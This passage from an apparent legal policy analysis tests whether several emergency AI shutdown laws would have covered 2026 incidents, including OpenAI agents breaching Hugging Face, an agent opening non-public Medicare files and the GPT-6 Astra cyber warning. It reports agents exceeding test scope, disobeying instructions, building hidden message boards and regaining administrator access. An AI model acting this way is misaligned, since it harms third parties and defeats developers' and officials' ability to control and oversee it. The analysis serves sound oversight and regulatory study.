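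A conclusive declaration was possible from 30 July. NC12 was not met, because infecting 15 systems does not make large-scale disruption likely unless the systems are unusually important. Opus 4.7 belongs to a line of models that Anthropic sells, so it would probably have met NC12's requirement that the system be widely available.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have a stronger argument against applying the testing exclusion than they had in OpenAI's case, because an evaluation with an accidental route to real companies was never a controlled environment. Anthropic could still call the evaluation "other structured testing".

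The second difficulty is showing that the model pursued an unintended goal. If the misconfiguration made a real company look like the target of the exercise, the model was doing what Anthropic had asked, and the mistake was Anthropic's. An unintended goal would then be hard to show. At OpenAI, by contrast, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a third party, possibly outside the intended scope, and carried on. The AI Kill Switch Act could therefore treat two similar break-ins differently because of what the models took their task to be. On the facts Anthropic disclosed, it is uncertain whether the Act's trigger would be met, and the earliest date it could be met is 30 July.

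The FRONTIER Act's trigger was probably not met. It does not depend on the model's goal, so a cyberattack on the wrong target still counts. But the Secretary would need evidence of a much larger danger, and correcting the evaluations would remove much of the risk they had created.

Article 93 was probably not met either. From 2 August, the Commission could have acted on Opus 4.7, but it would have had to show that the product was dangerous, and Anthropic's disclosure pointed mainly to a badly prepared test.

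### Non-public files on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about the access in September. California later cited it in a lawsuit against the company, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

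In October a spokesperson for OpenAI said the company was continuing a broader review of its models' activity and had notified the affected organisations. OpenAI may therefore have discovered the access only when it went through old records after the Hugging Face breach, which would be a monitoring problem. If staff already knew in June, the company chose to wait. Either way, an Australian official had nothing to act on before September, so that is the earliest date for a conclusive declaration.

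NC12 was not met, because reading files does not by itself close hospitals or endanger large numbers of people. Opening the files did compromise the portal's security, and a health system might well count as "relevant".

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to applying. Disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting counts as loss of control however small the harm, and a government health portal could be such a setting. If it was, and the agent was acting against instructions and outside the testing exclusion, the trigger was met and the Secretary could have used it in September.

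The FRONTIER Act does not define "cyberattack", so OpenAI could argue that reading files without permission is not one. Even if it is, the access alone does not show a risk on the scale the bill requires. By September, the June event was also poor evidence of a "present or impending" risk, unless similar agents were still behaving the same way.

The trigger in Article 93 of the EU AI Act was probably not met, because the article concerns a model's effects across the market and a single episode on one portal does not show a systemic risk. A breach of fundamental rights can still be a serious incident under the Act, and a person whose health records leak has a strong complaint.

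### The warning about GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability, Reuters reported. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model at that level could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

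Fortune (2026) wrote on 25 August that Astra had hit a critical safety threshold, which was more than OpenAI had claimed. The next day, OpenAI still said only that Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". It classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

A Secretary with a conclusive power could have turned this doubt into a legal fact on 7 August. OpenAI's test results would then have been irrelevant in court, even any that favoured Astra.

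NC12's first condition is not met, because Astra had not compromised anything. The AI Kill Switch Act also requires an incident, but it allows the Secretary to order "the covered entity" to take proportionate action and does not say that the action must concern the model that caused the incident. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says that this model came from the same family as Astra but had different final training. A Secretary could therefore cite that episode, if it counts as an incident, to justify restricting Astra. The family connection would support the order, but a court would want a stronger reason.

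The FRONTIER Act fits this case best. Astra was in development and internal use, and a dangerous cyber capability matches one of the bill's routes to catastrophe. The statement alone would have been weak support for an order, since it might have reflected only the limits of OpenAI's tests. But by August the Secretary also knew that in July, agents running another OpenAI model had breached an outside company without being told to. That breach was evidence that such agents might use a dangerous capability unprompted. Together with the statement about what Astra might be able to do, it could plausibly have supported a provisional order on 7 August.

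OpenAI's best defence would have been its stricter controls. A Secretary who could not explain why those controls were inadequate should probably have ordered further testing or tighter access rather than a complete suspension. The case for an order became stronger on 1 September, when the company, previously unsure of the classification, settled on one.

Article 93 could not apply before the release began on 3 September. From then on, the Commission could have cited OpenAI's classification as evidence if Astra was available in the EU. Whether a restriction was necessary would depend on how well the released version's safeguards worked.

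### Results and jurisdiction

"Available" in the table means that a declaration would have settled the matter in court. It does not mean that the facts justified one.

| Case | Conclusive declaration | NC12 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Available, 21 July | Not met: no catastrophic risk | Met if the testing exclusion ends when agents leave the test, 21 July | Arguable, 21 July, for about a week | Research model outside the article; probably not met for GPT-5.6 Sol |
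| Anthropic's three breaches | Available, 30 July | Not met: no catastrophic risk | Uncertain: testing exclusion and the model's goal; 30 July at the earliest | Probably not met: harm too small | Probably not met: the fault lay in the tests |
| Medicare portal | Available, September | Not met: no catastrophic risk | Met if the agent disobeyed instructions outside structured testing, September | Not met: harm too small | Probably not met: no systemic risk shown |
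| Astra warning | Available, 7 August | Not met: no compromise | Not met by Astra itself: no incident | Arguable, 7 August; stronger from 1 September | Not before release; arguable from 3 September |

Several of these results matter much less in practice once the parties are placed in their real countries. Neither American bill limits where the harm must occur, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could act on the Medicare access even though the files were Australian. Australia's government could use none of the five triggers, because none comes from an Australian text. It would have to rely on its own general laws or persuade the US government to act.

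A British minister might have had nothing useful to shut down, even with a valid emergency under NC12, because none of the accounts places the agents that attacked Hugging Face in a British data centre. She could have cut off access to Sol in Britain, but British users had not caused the breach. The EU can make demands of any developer that sells a model in its market, wherever the developer is based, but only about that model. A conclusive declaration binds the courts of the country whose law makes it conclusive, and an American court would have no reason to treat a British declaration as settling anything.

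### Why most of the triggers missed

Developers remove safeguards when they test for dangerous abilities, to learn what a model can do without them. Models are therefore least restrained during these tests, which are also the cases where the AI Kill Switch Act is least certain to apply. OpenAI ran the July evaluations without the filters and monitoring it uses for customers, and the hundredfold difference it later measured gives some idea of how much removing them can matter. The exclusion is meant to let companies stress-test their own models, and that purpose does not justify extending it to the servers of a company that never agreed to take part.

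Difficult tests may also provoke the behaviour. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An incident trigger does not account for task difficulty, but a regulator might have learned more from the list of unsolved tasks than from the list of damaged systems.

None of the cases came close to the damage that most of the texts describe, but this does not necessarily mean that the FRONTIER Act's threshold is too high. The Act's "single incident" is the future catastrophe, and the Secretary can use many small past incidents to predict one. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If those small incidents had a common cause, they may be better evidence that a large one is coming than a single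 serious breach would be.

However, the Secretary would need the details. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI did not provide detailed information about dozens of these incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson objects that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the spokesperson is right, that is a reason to treat the laboratories alike, but it offers little reassurance about the risk.

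Release status decided several of the remaining results. NC12 and Article 93 both depend on whether a model is available to the public or on the market. In the Hugging Face case, this made Sol legally more important than the model that drove the attack, even though Sol played a minor part. The FRONTIER Act does not depend on release, which is the main reason it can apply to Astra in August, while Article 93 cannot apply until September.

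Officials would also have learned of the incidents too late to prevent them. OpenAI's announcement came eight weeks after the internet access of 26 May. Anthropic's evaluations went back at least three months before its disclosure, and the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare files for at least two months. Such delays can prevent an order under a risk trigger, because the danger may have passed by the time an official can describe it. An incident trigger can still be met after the danger has passed. The draft sets no time limit, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could in theory still have issued an order about the July breach in November, though by then any substantial order would have been hard to justify as proportionate.

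The companies may not have broken any reporting law. Mission Local reports that an official in California's emergency services office said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the same of the breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. An emergency power added to SB 53 would have had the same reporting gap, and officials would have learned of the breach from the news.

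### Whether the companies' own pauses were enough

OpenAI paused work twice in July, with very different results. It took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations two days later, after its responders had fixed the fault they could see. An internal team had seen signs of the message board in May, but the leaders in charge either did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. The agents built a new message board the day after work resumed. This first pause is the strongest argument for an outside check, because OpenAI acted in good faith and still made the wrong decision to restart.

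The response after 20 July was much more thorough. Within a day, OpenAI began blocking the evaluation and initially cut the affected research systems off from outside networks. It shut down the family of research models, moved the weights into restricted storage and stopped training models derived from the one that drove the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

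An emergency order could hardly have worked faster than OpenAI's own response. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have had to consult two colleagues before deciding, while OpenAI's responders were already deleting the agents' accounts. The company has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No government department is likely to match that speed. In the first hours of an incident, the developer's own staff will almost always be the ones to stop it.

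The legal effect of a voluntary pause differs between the texts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a genuine and complete pause removes the activity that presents the risk, so it may also remove the power to issue an order. But the bill lets the Secretary act even if the developer could fix the problem itself, so a promise to pause is not enough to prevent an order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the incident has still occurred, and the pause affects only whether an order is proportionate. Under Article 93, the Commission could accept the pause as a commitment and make it binding. This may be the most sensible way to treat a company that has already done the right thing, although it would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model.

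An order could have added verification. OpenAI shut down the version on 29 July, six days after the reported end of all such work. The version saw little use, but a company's statement that it has stopped everything can be honest but incomplete, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have required officials to check. Inspectors might not have found the remaining version any sooner, since they would have relied on the same records, but the company would have had a stronger reason to search thoroughly before confirming that the work had stopped.

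A government could also have applied the same precautions to other companies. OpenAI's pause did not cover Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, which came to light nine days after OpenAI's announcement. None of the five triggers is well suited to imposing precautions on several companies at once, because each applies to one model, developer or data centre at a time. To make every laboratory check its tests on 22 July, a minister would have needed either several separate orders or an ordinary regulation.

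Control over the restart would probably have been the most valuable addition. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its technical report, without needing any official's approval. It may have been right that its new safeguards were ready, but it had also thought so on 7 July, and each week of delay was expensive for it. A FRONTIER Act order has to state the criteria for lifting it, so the conditions for resuming would have been written down before anyone was under pressure to declare them met.

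California is now seeking something similar through the courts. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and asked a judge to order the company to change its practices. The suit required no emergency trigger, but he filed it 118 days after OpenAI announced the breach, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. He seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation, which would mean little to OpenAI unless there were many thousands of violations. An injunction would matter more, because OpenAI could no longer relax the required safeguards without asking a judge.
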